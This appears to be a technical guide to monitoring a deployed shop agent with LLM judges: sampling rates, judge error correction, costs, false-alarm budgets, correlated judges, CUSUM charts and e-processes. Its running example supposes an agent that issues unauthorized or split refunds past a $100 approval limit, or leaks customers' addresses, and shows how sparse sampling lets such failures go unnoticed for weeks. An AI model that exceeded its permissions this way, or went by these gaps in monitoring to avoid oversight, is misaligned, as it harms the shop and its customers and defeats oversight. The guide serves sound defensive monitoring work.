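Suppose a judge with a recall of 0.22 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 4% of sessions. The estimated failure rate is (0.04 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.22 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.21, or about 14%. In 10,000 sessions, there would be about 1,429 failures. The judge would flag 314 of them and 86 of the 8,571 sound sessions, for a total of 400 flags, or 4% of sessions.

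The result is very sensitive to the specificity. The table keeps the flagged rate at 4% and the recall at 0.22.

| Specificity | Estimated true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.98 | 10% |
| 0.97 | 5% |
| 0.96 | 0% |

Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 sound sessions, which is compatible with any specificity from 0.964 to 1, so a test of that size could not distinguish between most of these rows. The 14% is only an illustration, because the recall of 0.22 behind it comes from the ordering agent, where it could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. With a specificity of 0.99, the low end of that range would put the true failure rate at 57% and the high end would put it at 6%. The recall is also a share of patterns, while the formula needs a share of sessions, and Zhang and colleagues never measured specificity.

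A company has to use sessions that people have graded to measure how often its judge catches a failure and how often it passes a good session. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured the equivalent rates for GPT-5.4, which had to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. It was right on 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. Failures in live traffic are rarer than matching pairs were in that test. If 5% of sessions were faulty, reviewers would have to read about 1,400 random sessions to find 70 failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the human grading between faulty and good sessions to narrow the margin of error.

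*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a weak judge makes the correction unstable because the denominator gets close to zero. Mohammadi's reply-only judge had a recall of 0.61 and a specificity of 0.67, so the denominator is 0.61 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.28, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate shifts the estimate by about 3.5 points.

The formula also assumes that recall stays the same. Suppose a judge with no false alarms catches 60% of vague replies and 10% of split refunds. If 5% of sessions fail with vague replies and another 5% with split refunds, the judge flags 3.5% of sessions, and correcting for a recall of 0.35 gives the true failure rate of 10%. If an update then eliminates the vague replies and doubles the split refunds, 10% of sessions still fail and the failures are more harmful, but the judge flags only 1% of sessions and the corrected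 estimate drops to 2.9%.

The correction fails when the judge flags nothing. With the recall and specificity from the worked case, it gives an impossible estimate of −0.01 / 0.21, or about −5%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate is negative whenever the flagged rate is lower than the false-positive rate. Setting the estimate to zero, as some researchers do, would be wrong for the ordering agent, because the review confirmed 23 defects in the 100 conversations that its gate had passed.

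Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing gives no information about the true failure rate. That is right for their gate, which could not respond to quality failures and so had zero recall for them. With no false alarms, the formula becomes 0 / 0, and any true rate fits. A lack of flags is more informative when the judge works. A judge that normally flags 4% of sessions would flag none out of 100 less than 2% of the time, so that result would suggest that something had changed. To find out whether a judge that flags nothing is working, a company has to send some known failures through the whole system and check whether they trigger an alert.

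## How much traffic to score

A judge can't catch failures in sessions it doesn't score, and most companies have it score only a sample. The right sample size depends on the failure a team wants to detect. Suppose the shop has grown and its agent now handles 50,000 sessions a day. The judge scores a random 5% of them, which is 2,500 a day or about 104 an hour. That is enough to detect a general decline within hours, but a rare kind of misbehavior could go unnoticed for weeks.

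### Detecting a fall in the pass rate

The judge normally passes 95% of sessions, and after an update it passes only 92%. The daily pass rate also varies by chance. If the true pass rate is p and the judge scores n sessions, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.218/√n at 95% and 0.271/√n at 92%.

The alarm threshold has to lie between the two rates. For a healthy agent to have only a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations below 95%. For the worsened agent to have an 80% chance of setting it off (80% power), the threshold must be 0.842 standard deviations above 92%. The smallest sample that allows both is the one where these two distances add up to the three-point gap:

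1.645 × 0.218/√n + 0.842 × 0.271/√n = 0.03

So √n is about 19.6 and n is about 380. At 104 scores an hour, that takes less than four hours.

| Pass rate falls from 95% to | Scored sessions needed | Time at 5% sampling | Time if the judge scores everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3,100 | 30 hours | 90 minutes |
| 92% | 380 | 3.7 hours | 11 minutes |
| 90% | 150 | 1.4 hours | 4 minutes |

The formula doesn't include the agent's total traffic. When the shop had 2,000 sessions a day, it also needed 380 scores to detect this fall, which would have taken almost four days to collect at 5% sampling. A sampling rate that suits one company may therefore be useless to another.

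The calculation assumes that the shop knows its normal pass rate exactly and runs the test once. Repeating the test every hour would cause more false alarms. The three-point drop is also in the judge's grades, which may understate the drop in quality. If the judge catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of sound sessions, a rise in real failures from 5% to 8% raises the share of sessions it flags only from 4.0% to 5.7%. Detecting that change takes about 850 sessions, or eight hours.

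### Waiting for a rare failure

Now suppose that one session in 10,000 ends in an unauthorized refund, and that the judge recognizes 60% of the ones it reads. The expected number of true flags is:

50,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.15 a day

The average wait for the first true flag is 1/0.15 days, or about a week, but it could easily be longer. If the refunds occur independently, the chance of having no true flag after t days is e^(−0.15t). That falls to 5% when 0.15t reaches 3.0, so the shop has to wait 20 days for a 95% chance of at least one true flag. By then the agent has issued about 100 unauthorized refunds.

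If the judge scored every session, it would produce three true flags a day. The average wait for one would be eight hours, and the shop would have a 95% chance of getting one within a day. The pass rate wouldn't help at either sampling rate, because it would fall by only 0.01 percentage points even with a perfect judge. A reviewer would also have to recognize the true flag among many false ones.

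### Choosing which sessions to score

Uniform random sampling gives every session the same chance of selection. It is the best choice when a team has no idea where failures will occur, and its averages need no correction. The team still has to choose whether to sample traces, sessions or customers. Fiddler's *Configure evaluator downsampling*, part of the manual for a monitoring product, describes a method that keeps each trace whole by selecting or skipping all its steps together. But if a split refund extends over three separately sampled sessions, the judge has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of reading all three. If the shop sampled customers instead and scored all of their sessions, the chance would be 1 in 20.

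Sampling within groups helps when a failure affects only some of them. Say the shop has 20 product categories of equal size and the pass rate in one of them drops from 95% to 75%. The overall rate falls by just one point, which takes 30 hours to detect. A separate test for each category can detect the drop after about 35 scored sessions from the bad one, or seven hours, even with a threshold strict enough to allow for 20 tests. Smaller categories would take longer, so the shop might want to sample them at a higher rate.

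Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the same idea on chatbot replies divided into six topics. A cheap judge scored every reply and a strong judge scored some of them. Li then simulated a mild decline in one topic, on a criterion where the cheap judge's scores did not reflect the decline. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected it, even when the strong judge scored 30% of replies, but one that tested each topic separately detected it with the same budget.

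A team can also score every session that contains a risky action. If 2,000 of the shop's daily sessions include a refund call, the judge could score all of those and a random 500 of the other 48,000. The total is still 2,500, but the judge now produces three true flags a day instead of 0.15. This works only because the shop guessed correctly where the misbehavior would be. If the agent instead gave out customers' addresses just as rarely, but in sessions without a refund call, the first true flag would take 32 days on average, almost five times as long as with uniform sampling.

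The last option is to have a cheap judge score every session and pass the most suspicious ones to a strong judge. LangChain's *Online evaluations* describes such a filter, which runs a second judge only if the first gave a score below, say, 0.5. Suppose the cheap judge passes on 5% of sessions, and these include 70% of the unauthorized refunds. If the strong judge flags 60% of those refunds, the combined recall is 42%, or 2.1 true flags a day.

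The strong judge never reads what the cheap one lets through, so it can't catch bad replies that the cheap one misses. In Li's experiments, one rule that used the cheap judge's scores to decide when to call the strong judge called it for about three quarters of the items. Another didn't react at all, because the cheap judge rated the bad replies too highly. Li had more success with a rule that sampled more heavily as evidence of a decline built up in the strong judge's own grades, but on the faintest declines it only matched a fixed sampling rate with the same budget. This is consistent with a proof by Sfyraki and Wang, which Li cites, that a related kind of adaptive sampling has no advantage over a fixed rate in very large samples.

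### Correcting a biased sample

Scoring every refund session but only a sample of the others distorts the average pass rate. Suppose refund sessions are harder, so 80% of them pass, compared with 95.6% of the others. If the judge scores 2,000 refund sessions and 500 others, 2,078 of the 2,500 pass, or 83%, while the true rate for all 50,000 sessions is 95%. The uncorrected rate can also change even if the agent's work stays the same. If refund sessions dropped to 1,000 a day and the judge scored 1,500 others, the uncorrected rate would jump from 83% to 89%, although the true rate would rise only from 95.0% to 95.3%.

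The remedy is to weight each session by the inverse of its chance of selection. Every refund session was certain to be selected, so its weight is 1. The other scored sessions each had a chance of 500 in 48,000, so each has a weight of 96. The corrected pass rate is:

(1,600 × 1 + 478 × 96) / 50,000 = 95.0%

This makes the average less precise, because most of the result now depends on 500 sessions. The estimate's standard deviation is about 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 for 2,500 random sessions, and detecting a fall from 95% to 92% takes roughly 15 hours instead of four. A team that wants both early flags and a precise average needs a bigger budget or has to decide which matters more.

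Weighting can't correct a sample if some sessions had no chance of selection, and spending limits can easily cause this. Microsoft's *Monitor agents with the Agent Monitoring Dashboard* gives a default limit of 100 evaluation runs an hour. The shop's agent finishes 100 sessions in about three minutes, so unless the team also set a low sampling rate, the judge would skip every session in the other 57 minutes of each hour. LangChain pauses a judge that reaches its weekly spending limit until Monday, so a judge that reaches the limit on Friday scores no sessions over the weekend. TruLens, an evaluation toolkit, labels each skipped record as not sampled, throttled or over budget, so a team can at least find these gaps.

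### Combining two judges' averages

The earlier method of correcting a judge's average with a few human grades also works with two judges. A cheap judge reads every session, and a strong judge reads a random sample to supply the correction:

estimated pass rate = C(all) + [S(sampled) − C(sampled)]

C is the share of sessions the cheap judge passes, and S is the share the strong judge passes. Suppose the cheap judge passes 97.0% of all 50,000 sessions. In a random sample of 2,500, it passes 2,430 (97.2%) and the strong judge passes 2,380 (95.2%). The cheap judge's pass rate is two points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all sessions is 97.0 − 2.0 = 95.0%.

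Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions assume the choice of sessions doesn't depend on earlier results. Some newer versions drop that assumption.

How much the cheap judge helps depends on how often the two judges disagree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the variance for pass/fail grades, using human labels as the reference. With the strong judge as the reference instead, it is approximately:

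variance = C(1 − C)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here n is the number of sessions the cheap judge scores, m is the number of sessions in the sample, d is the share of the sample on which the judges disagree, and b is the average difference between their scores. If the judges disagree on 76 of the 2,500 sampled sessions, d is 3.0%. If b is 2.0%, the result is as precise as the strong judge's average over nearly 3,800 sessions, about 50% more than the sample contains.

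If the judges disagreed on 6% of sessions with the same average difference, the estimate would be less precise than the strong judge's 2,500 grades alone. An improved version, PPI++, avoids this by adjusting how much the cheap judge's grades count. Neither version helps with the rare refunds, because both estimate an average and the strong judge still reads only 5% of sessions. Any errors the strong judge makes also carry over into the estimate.

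### What judging costs

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of one of the strongest public models as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, costs $1 and $5, according to eesel's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026). A transcript at Grafana's size limit is roughly 8,000 tokens. With another 2,000 tokens for the rubric, policy and tool list, and 500 for the grades and reasons, one session costs:

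- Fable 5.2: 10,000 × $8/1,000,000 + 500 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.10
- Haiku 4.5: 10,000 × $1/1,000,000 + 500 × $5/1,000,000 = $0.0125

The table uses Fable 5.2 as the strong judge and Haiku 4.5 as the cheap one, with the recall figures assumed above.

| Plan | Cost a day | True flags a day | Wait for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge on a random 5% | $250 | 0.15 | 20 days |
| Strong judge on all refund sessions and 500 others | $250 | 3 | 1 day |
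| Cheap judge on everything, strong judge on the most suspicious 5% | $875 | 2.1 | 1.4 days |
| Strong judge on everything | $5,000 | 3 | 1 day |

Caching can lower these costs because the rubric, policy and tool list are the same for every session. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read cached text with Fable 5.2, which would cut the strong judge's bill by about 16%. Customers can also combine this discount with the one for batch processing, which suits a judge because nobody is waiting for its answer. But if the judge writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each grade, the extra output adds $0.08 and nearly doubles the price.

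If the aim is only to estimate the pass rate, the two-judge estimate isn't worth the money at these prices. Running Haiku on every session costs $625 a day and adds as much precision as about 1,300 more Fable scores, which would cost $130. The two-judge estimate makes sense if the cheap judge already reads everything to look for misbehavior, if it agrees with the strong judge much more closely, or if people provide the reference grades. Li's strong judge cost eight times as much per call as the cheap one. The full monitor, including regular checks on the judge, cost about 64% as much as using the strong judge on everything.

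Whether full scoring is worth $5,000 a day depends on the harm. Five unauthorized $240 refunds a day cost the shop $1,200. If the shop stops the refunds at the first true flag, scoring everything instead of a random 5% shortens the average wait from 6.7 days to eight hours and saves about $7,600 in refunds. But it costs an extra $4,750 every day, even when the agent behaves, so full scoring would pay off for this kind of misbehavior only if a new episode began every day or two. The extra cost could be well worth it if each bad session exposed thousands of customers' records.

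### What product guides recommend

Companies that sell these systems differ widely in their defaults and advice. AWS's *OnlineEvaluationConfig*, the manual for a code library, gives a default sampling rate of 10%. AWS's *SamplingConfig*, which describes the underlying service, instead requires the customer to choose a rate between 0.01% and 100%. An example for a healthcare agent in AWS's *Create online evaluations* uses 80%. Braintrust's *Score production traces* recommends rates by type of application, while Splunk's *Configure evaluators* suggests scoring everything during development and a small sample in production. Grafana's *Set up and monitor online evaluation* advises starting with a "conservative sample rate" for its ready-made safety judges but gives no figure.

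| Company | Default | Recommendation or example | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler | 100% | 5–20% for trends, never below about 1% | Cost and statistical noise |
| AWS | 10% in the code library | 80% in one example | None for either figure |
| Microsoft | At most 100 runs an hour | None | None |
| Databricks | None stated | 100% for safety and security, 5–20% for expensive judges | Coverage against cost |
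| Braintrust | None stated | 1–10% at high volume, 50–100% at low volume or for critical uses | Coverage against cost |
| LangChain | None stated | 10% as an example | Cost |
| Google Cloud | None stated | A percentage and a cap on each run, with no figures | Cost |

Only Fiddler gives statistical reasons. It advises scoring at least 1,000 traces in each monitoring period and warns that a 10% sample of a few hundred daily traces gives no reliable signal. This is sensible advice for tracking trends, since by the formula above 1,000 scores are enough to detect a fall from 95% to about 93%. The shop could reach that number in a day by scoring 2% of its traffic. Fiddler also says that scoring 5–20% of traces often shows trends as well as scoring all of them, and it recommends scoring everything when each trace needs a grade, as for compliance.

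Databricks comes closest to distinguishing common from rare failures, because it recommends scoring all traffic for safety whatever the volume. Grafana advises a low rate, even though one of its judges looks for unauthorized tool actions. A low rate may be reasonable for a trial period, while people check whether the judge's flags are accurate. If the shop kept the rate at 5% afterward, it could again wait 20 days or more for a flag.

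A low scoring rate does less damage if the company keeps the traces it didn't score. Fiddler stores them all, and a team can score old ones by creating a new rule with a higher rate, since a rule with the same rate would skip the same traces again. After its first true flag, the shop could use Fable 5.2 to score the past 30 days of refund sessions for about $6,000. The judge would find about 90 of the 150 unauthorized refunds from that period, and the shop could try to recover the money.

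## How to set a false-alarm budget

If the judge scores all 50,000 of the shop's daily sessions, it flags three of the five unauthorized refunds. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 500 sound sessions. At three minutes per flag, one person would need about 25 hours to check a day's flags. The shop therefore has to set a false-alarm budget, which is the number of false alarms it can handle. It needs separate budgets for flags on single sessions, which people read one by one, and for alarms on averages, which may wake an engineer at night.

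### Flags on single sessions

Suppose the shop's staff can handle five false flags a day. The judge can then wrongly flag at most 5 of the 49,995 sound sessions, or 0.01%, which is a hundredth of its current rate.

| Recall | False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 3 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 1% | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 3 | 50 | 6% |
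| 60% | 0.01% | 3 | 5 | 38% |

Perfect recall would hardly improve precision, because good sessions outnumber bad ones by about 10,000 to 1. People often overlook this when they hear that a test is 99% accurate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the argument to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%.

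Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate false alarms if they made up no more than about half of all alarms. That may be optimistic, because studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would have lost faith in the alarm by then, though nobody had run such experiments in computer security. By Axelsson's standard, five false flags a day are too many for the shop, because they would outnumber the three true ones.

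Proving in advance that a judge meets the 0.01% limit would take a test on about 30,000 sound sessions with no false flags. It is easier to measure the rate on live traffic. Nearly all live sessions are sound, so the rate is roughly the number of flags that reviewers reject divided by the total number of sessions.

The shop can also reduce false flags without a better judge. Only 2,000 of its daily sessions include a refund call, and an unauthorized refund can't happen in the others. If the judge answers the permissions question only for those 2,000, it produces 20 false flags a day instead of 500 and loses none of the true flags. The judge then needs a false-positive rate of 0.25% to stay within the budget, which is far more realistic.

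### A second judge

Another option is to have a second judge reread the flagged sessions and forward only those it also flags. If it had the same error rates as the first judge and their errors were independent, it would wrongly confirm 1% of the 500 false flags, or five, which is exactly the budget. The two judges would both flag 1.8 of the five real cases (5 × 0.6 × 0.6).

In practice, judges often make mistakes on the same sessions. If each judge wrongly flags a share p of the sound sessions, and r is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), the share that both wrongly flag is:

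p² + r × p(1 − p)

When p is 1%, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the number of false flags. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports much higher correlations when judges had to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. The table applies these figures to the shop, although correlations between false flags on agent sessions could differ.

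| Second judge | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 3.0 | 0.6% |
| Independent errors | 5 | 1.8 | 26% |
| Correlation of 0.07 | 40 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 282 | 2.5 | 0.9% |

A small open model seems to be the better partner, but those in the study were right only about two thirds of the time, so in practice its error rate would probably be much higher than the table assumes.

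Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of r carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, making it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

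Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested an arrangement closer to the shop's, in which a cheap classifier applies a rubric first and a language model takes over the uncertain cases. The language models repeated 96% of one classifier's most confident errors and 86.5% of another's, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated them too. Some of these shared errors may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters, since most judges graded more harshly than the raters did. Even with the best possible settings, passing cases to a second judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

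Shared errors can also lower recall. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Two judges that misread the $100 limit as the agent did would therefore both pass a split refund.

A second check is most useful if it relies on different evidence. If the judge flags a session because it missed a supervisor's approval, code that adds up the refunds and searches the approval system can reject the flag. The code can also fail, for example when the approval system is down, but there is no reason to expect it to fail on the sessions that a language model misjudges.

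### Error budgets and burn rates

Site reliability engineers have a widely used method for setting alarms on averages, which starts from a service-level objective, a target for how often a service must succeed over a set period. If the target is 99.9% over 30 days, 0.1% of requests may fail, and this allowance is the error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* bases its alarms on the burn rate, which is the actual failure rate divided by the allowed one. The budget lasts exactly 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and three days at a burn rate of 10.

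Google tried simpler rules first. An alarm that goes off whenever failures exceed 0.1% over ten minutes could sound 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Requiring the failure rate to stay high for an hour reduces unnecessary alarms, but a total outage would use up 140% of the monthly budget before the alarm sounded. Google's recommended rules therefore combine several burn rates, each measured over a long window, to check that the problem is big enough to matter, and a short window, to check that it is still happening. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* describes the same scheme in a commercial product.

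The last two columns of the table give the failure rate that each alarm requires under two different targets.

| Burn rate | Long and short window | Budget used | Response | 99.9% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour, 5 minutes | 2% | Call an engineer | 1.44% | 72% |
| 6 | 6 hours, 30 minutes | 5% | Call an engineer | 0.6% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 day, 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket | 0.3% | 15% |
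| 1 | 3 days, 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket | 0.1% | 5% |

(The figure of 14.4 comes from the 720 hours in 30 days. Using 2% of the budget in one hour means using 14.4 hours' worth.)

These thresholds work for web servers, which almost always succeed, but not for an agent with a 95% quality target. The shop's agent could fail in seven out of ten sessions without setting off the fastest alarm. If its pass rate falls to 92%, the burn rate is only 8% / 5% = 1.6, which can trigger only the last alarm in the table. But that alarm would be on about half the time even if nothing had changed, because the agent normally passes 95% of sessions, which is a burn rate of 1. Lowering the target to 94% would reduce these false alarms, but the three-day average would then take 24 hours to cross the threshold after a fall to 92%.

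Google notes that with a target of 90%, even a total outage would not set off the one-hour alarm, and it advises teams with unusual targets to adjust the settings. The shop would need burn rates much closer to 1, where random variation matters more.

Sampling adds to that variation. If the judge scores 5% of sessions, a five-minute window contains about nine scores, and a single failure gives a burn rate of about 2. Google describes the same problem for services with few users. It suggests adding artificial requests or pooling related services, but warns that successful artificial requests can hide the errors that real users get. It is easier for the shop to lengthen the windows or score more sessions.

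The judge's own mistakes also use up the error budget. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a perfect agent would appear to fail in 1% of sessions, which is a fifth of the budget under a 95% target. Under a 99.9% target, it is a burn rate of 10, which would use up the month's budget in three days. Missed failures make the burn rate look lower than it is. If the true pass rate is 92% and the judge catches 60% of failures, it flags 5.7% of sessions, and the burn rate under the 95% target appears to be 1.1 instead of 1.6. A target for the judge's grades should therefore start from the share of sessions that the judge normally flags.

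An error budget also treats all failures alike. Under the 95% target, five unauthorized refunds use up only 0.2% of a day's allowance, so a burn rate is no better than an average at revealing them. The shop should instead have someone review every permissions or honesty flag.

### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

With thresholds low enough to catch a fall to 92%, the number of checks becomes important. Suppose the shop tests the pass rate once a day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is:

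1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that standard tests assume someone chose the sample size before looking at the data. Continuous monitoring violates that assumption. In Li's experiments, a test repeated on a rolling window raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Scientists have the same problem when they collect data until a result becomes significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

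The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 30 tests, which allows each a 0.17% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a fall from 95% to 92% with 80% power then takes about 840 scores instead of 380, still well below the 2,500 the shop collects each day at 5% sampling. But the shop has to fix the number of tests in advance, and each test uses only that day's scores, so several slightly bad days in a row can't together trigger an alarm.

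### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small signs of decline. Hospitals use it to monitor surgeons, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the rule for outcomes that are either good or bad. For the shop, it works like this:

1. Choose the normal failure rate (5%) and the rate worth catching (8%).
2. Start at zero. For each failed session, add ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.470. For each passed session, subtract 0.032, since ln(0.92/0.95) = −0.032.
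3. If the total drops below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

At the normal rate, 100 sessions contain five failures on average, which changes the total by 5 × 0.470 − 95 × 0.032 = −0.7, so the total keeps returning to zero. With eight failures per 100 sessions, the total rises by about 0.8 and eventually reaches the threshold.

The false-alarm budget determines the threshold. The average number of scores before a false alarm is the chart's in-control average run length. At 2,500 scores a day, a budget of one false alarm a month means an average run length of 75,000. A standard approximation gives these thresholds and delays:

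| False alarms, on average | Threshold | Scores needed to detect a fall to 92% | Time at 5% sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 4.7 | 480 | 4.6 hours |
| One a month | 6.1 | 650 | 6.3 hours |
| One a year | 8.6 | 960 | 9.2 hours |

A team that is tired of false alarms can go from one a month to one a year if it accepts detecting problems only three hours later.

A table from JMP, a statistics program, compares the CUSUM with a simpler chart that tests each new value alone. When nothing has changed, the CUSUM runs for an average of 465 values before a false alarm, and the simpler chart runs for 370. When the average shifts by half a standard deviation, the CUSUM takes an average of 38 values to detect the change, and the simpler chart takes 155. The simpler chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that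 if the failure rates before and after the change are known, no method with the same average run before a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay than the CUSUM.

A chart set to average one false alarm a month has about a 63% chance of raising at least one in any 30 days. How often it raises an alarm is sensitive to the assumed normal pass rate. If the true pass rate were 94.5% instead of 95%, the same chart would raise an alarm about every six days. Those alarms are useful if the agent has become slightly worse, but a nuisance if the shop merely overestimated its normal pass rate by half a point.

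In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) used four years of hospital records to estimate how often newborns had a low Apgar score, which rates a baby's condition shortly after birth. They then monitored the following year's births, with separate charts for first-time mothers and for women who had given birth before. The shop could similarly keep one chart for refund sessions, which are harder, and another for all other sessions. On a single chart, a week with many refunds could look like a decline in the agent's quality.

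Each additional chart needs a share of the budget. With four rubric items and 20 product categories, the shop would have 80 charts, which would produce 80 false alarms a month at one per chart. To keep the total at one a month, each chart may raise a false alarm only once in 80 months. That requires a higher threshold, which takes roughly 500 more scores per chart to reach, or about four days for a category with 125 scores a day.

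### E-processes

The CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average, while an e-process limits the chance that one ever occurs. Ramdas and colleagues explain the e-process as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose the shop starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is still 5%. After each failed session, it multiplies its money by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6. After each passed session, it multiplies it by 0.92/0.95 = 0.968. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is:

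0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1

The bet is fair, so the shop can expect no profit. If the failure rate has risen to 8%, the shop's money typically doubles about every 86 scores. The shop raises an alarm when its money reaches $20.

In a fair game that starts with $1 and doesn't allow debt, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a player who stopped at $20 would end up with more than $1 on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. The shop's chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often it checks its money and however long it continues. If the decline and the bet begin at the same time, the alarm takes about 390 scores, or less than four hours.

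The logarithms of 1.6 and 0.968 are 0.470 and −0.032, the same steps as in the CUSUM. But the CUSUM resets to zero whenever it would fall below it, which is like topping the player's money up to $1 whenever it falls lower. With free top-ups, the player will eventually reach any target, so a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm.

Without top-ups, the player loses nearly all their money over a long healthy period. One normal day would typically reduce the shop's $1 to about three millionths of a cent. If the agent got worse the next day, the balance would take about 24 hours, rather than four, to reach $20. Better strategies adjust the stake. Li's monitor, for example, sets each stake using only earlier results and can bet nothing.

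Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet at every observation and combining the bets. The combined method, an e-detector, again limits the average frequency of false alarms, but it doesn't need a precise model of the data. They tested it on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, assuming only that no game's margin would exceed 80 points. With a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 games on average, it detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James's return. The method is slower because it assumes less. For the shop's pass/fail grades and a limit of one false alarm a month, a CUSUM-style e-detector would need about 12 hours to detect a fall to 92%, twice as long as the ordinary CUSUM.

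The ordinary chart's advantage depends on accurate calibration. Li compared a betting method with a chart related to the CUSUM on the same streams of grades, after calibrating the chart on 60 streams with no change. Both kept false alarms below 10%. On one dataset, the betting method detected a slight but real change in 97% of runs and the chart in 8%. On another, the figures were 83% and 40%. Li developed the betting method, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other data.

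Teams don't have to program these methods themselves. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library with a monitor of this kind, which uses a few human grades to correct the judge's average. The monitor's limit on false alarms holds only if each batch of traffic contains enough human grades. After a real alarm, the team still has to establish a new baseline, because, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a detected change may invalidate the old calibration.

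### How many alarms people can handle

The statistics can meet almost any false-alarm budget, but the size of the budget depends on how much work the staff can handle. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing the problem and writing the follow-up. Google therefore allows at most two incidents per 12-hour shift. It wants the typical shift to have none, because a component that causes an incident every day leaves no time for anything unexpected.

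Google's *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team that had that budget but regularly got five incidents per shift. Its engineers had time only to stop the immediate damage, not to find causes, and some left. The same chapter quotes a reader whose colleagues got about 100 alerts in 24 hours, ignored many of them and lost sight of the real problems. Shankar and colleagues heard similar accounts from machine-learning engineers. Ignored alarms are also a security risk. Axelsson mentions old advice for burglars to break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

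At the shop, a flag on a single session should therefore go to a review queue, not to an engineer's phone. A confirmed unauthorized refund is a good reason to call someone, because withdrawing the agent's refund permission stops further losses. If one faulty update causes all five unauthorized refunds a day, the software should group their alerts as one incident. A fall in the pass rate to 92% can usually wait until the next working day. Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, sorts its alerts in much the same way and calls engineers only for problems that need immediate attention.

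Google recommends running a new alert in test mode for about a week, when it might only email its author. The team then uses the number of alerts to predict how much of the budget the new alert will use, and decides whether to accept it. A week is long enough to test the judge's flags, which arrive every day. It is too short for a CUSUM with a budget of one false alarm a month, because a chart that meets that budget has about a 79% chance of raising no alarm in a week. The shop would learn more by running the chart on several months of stored grades from when the agent was working normally.

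## How to tell a changed judge from a changed agent

A well-calibrated chart can show that grades have fallen, but not why. Suppose the shop's chart raises an alarm because the pass rate has dropped from 95% to 92%. Rolling back the agent's last update is the right response if the agent got worse, but it discards a good update if something else changed. The drop has four likely causes.

| What changed | Example at the shop | Right response |
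|---|---|---|
| The agent | A new model version skips the eligibility check | Roll it back or fix it |
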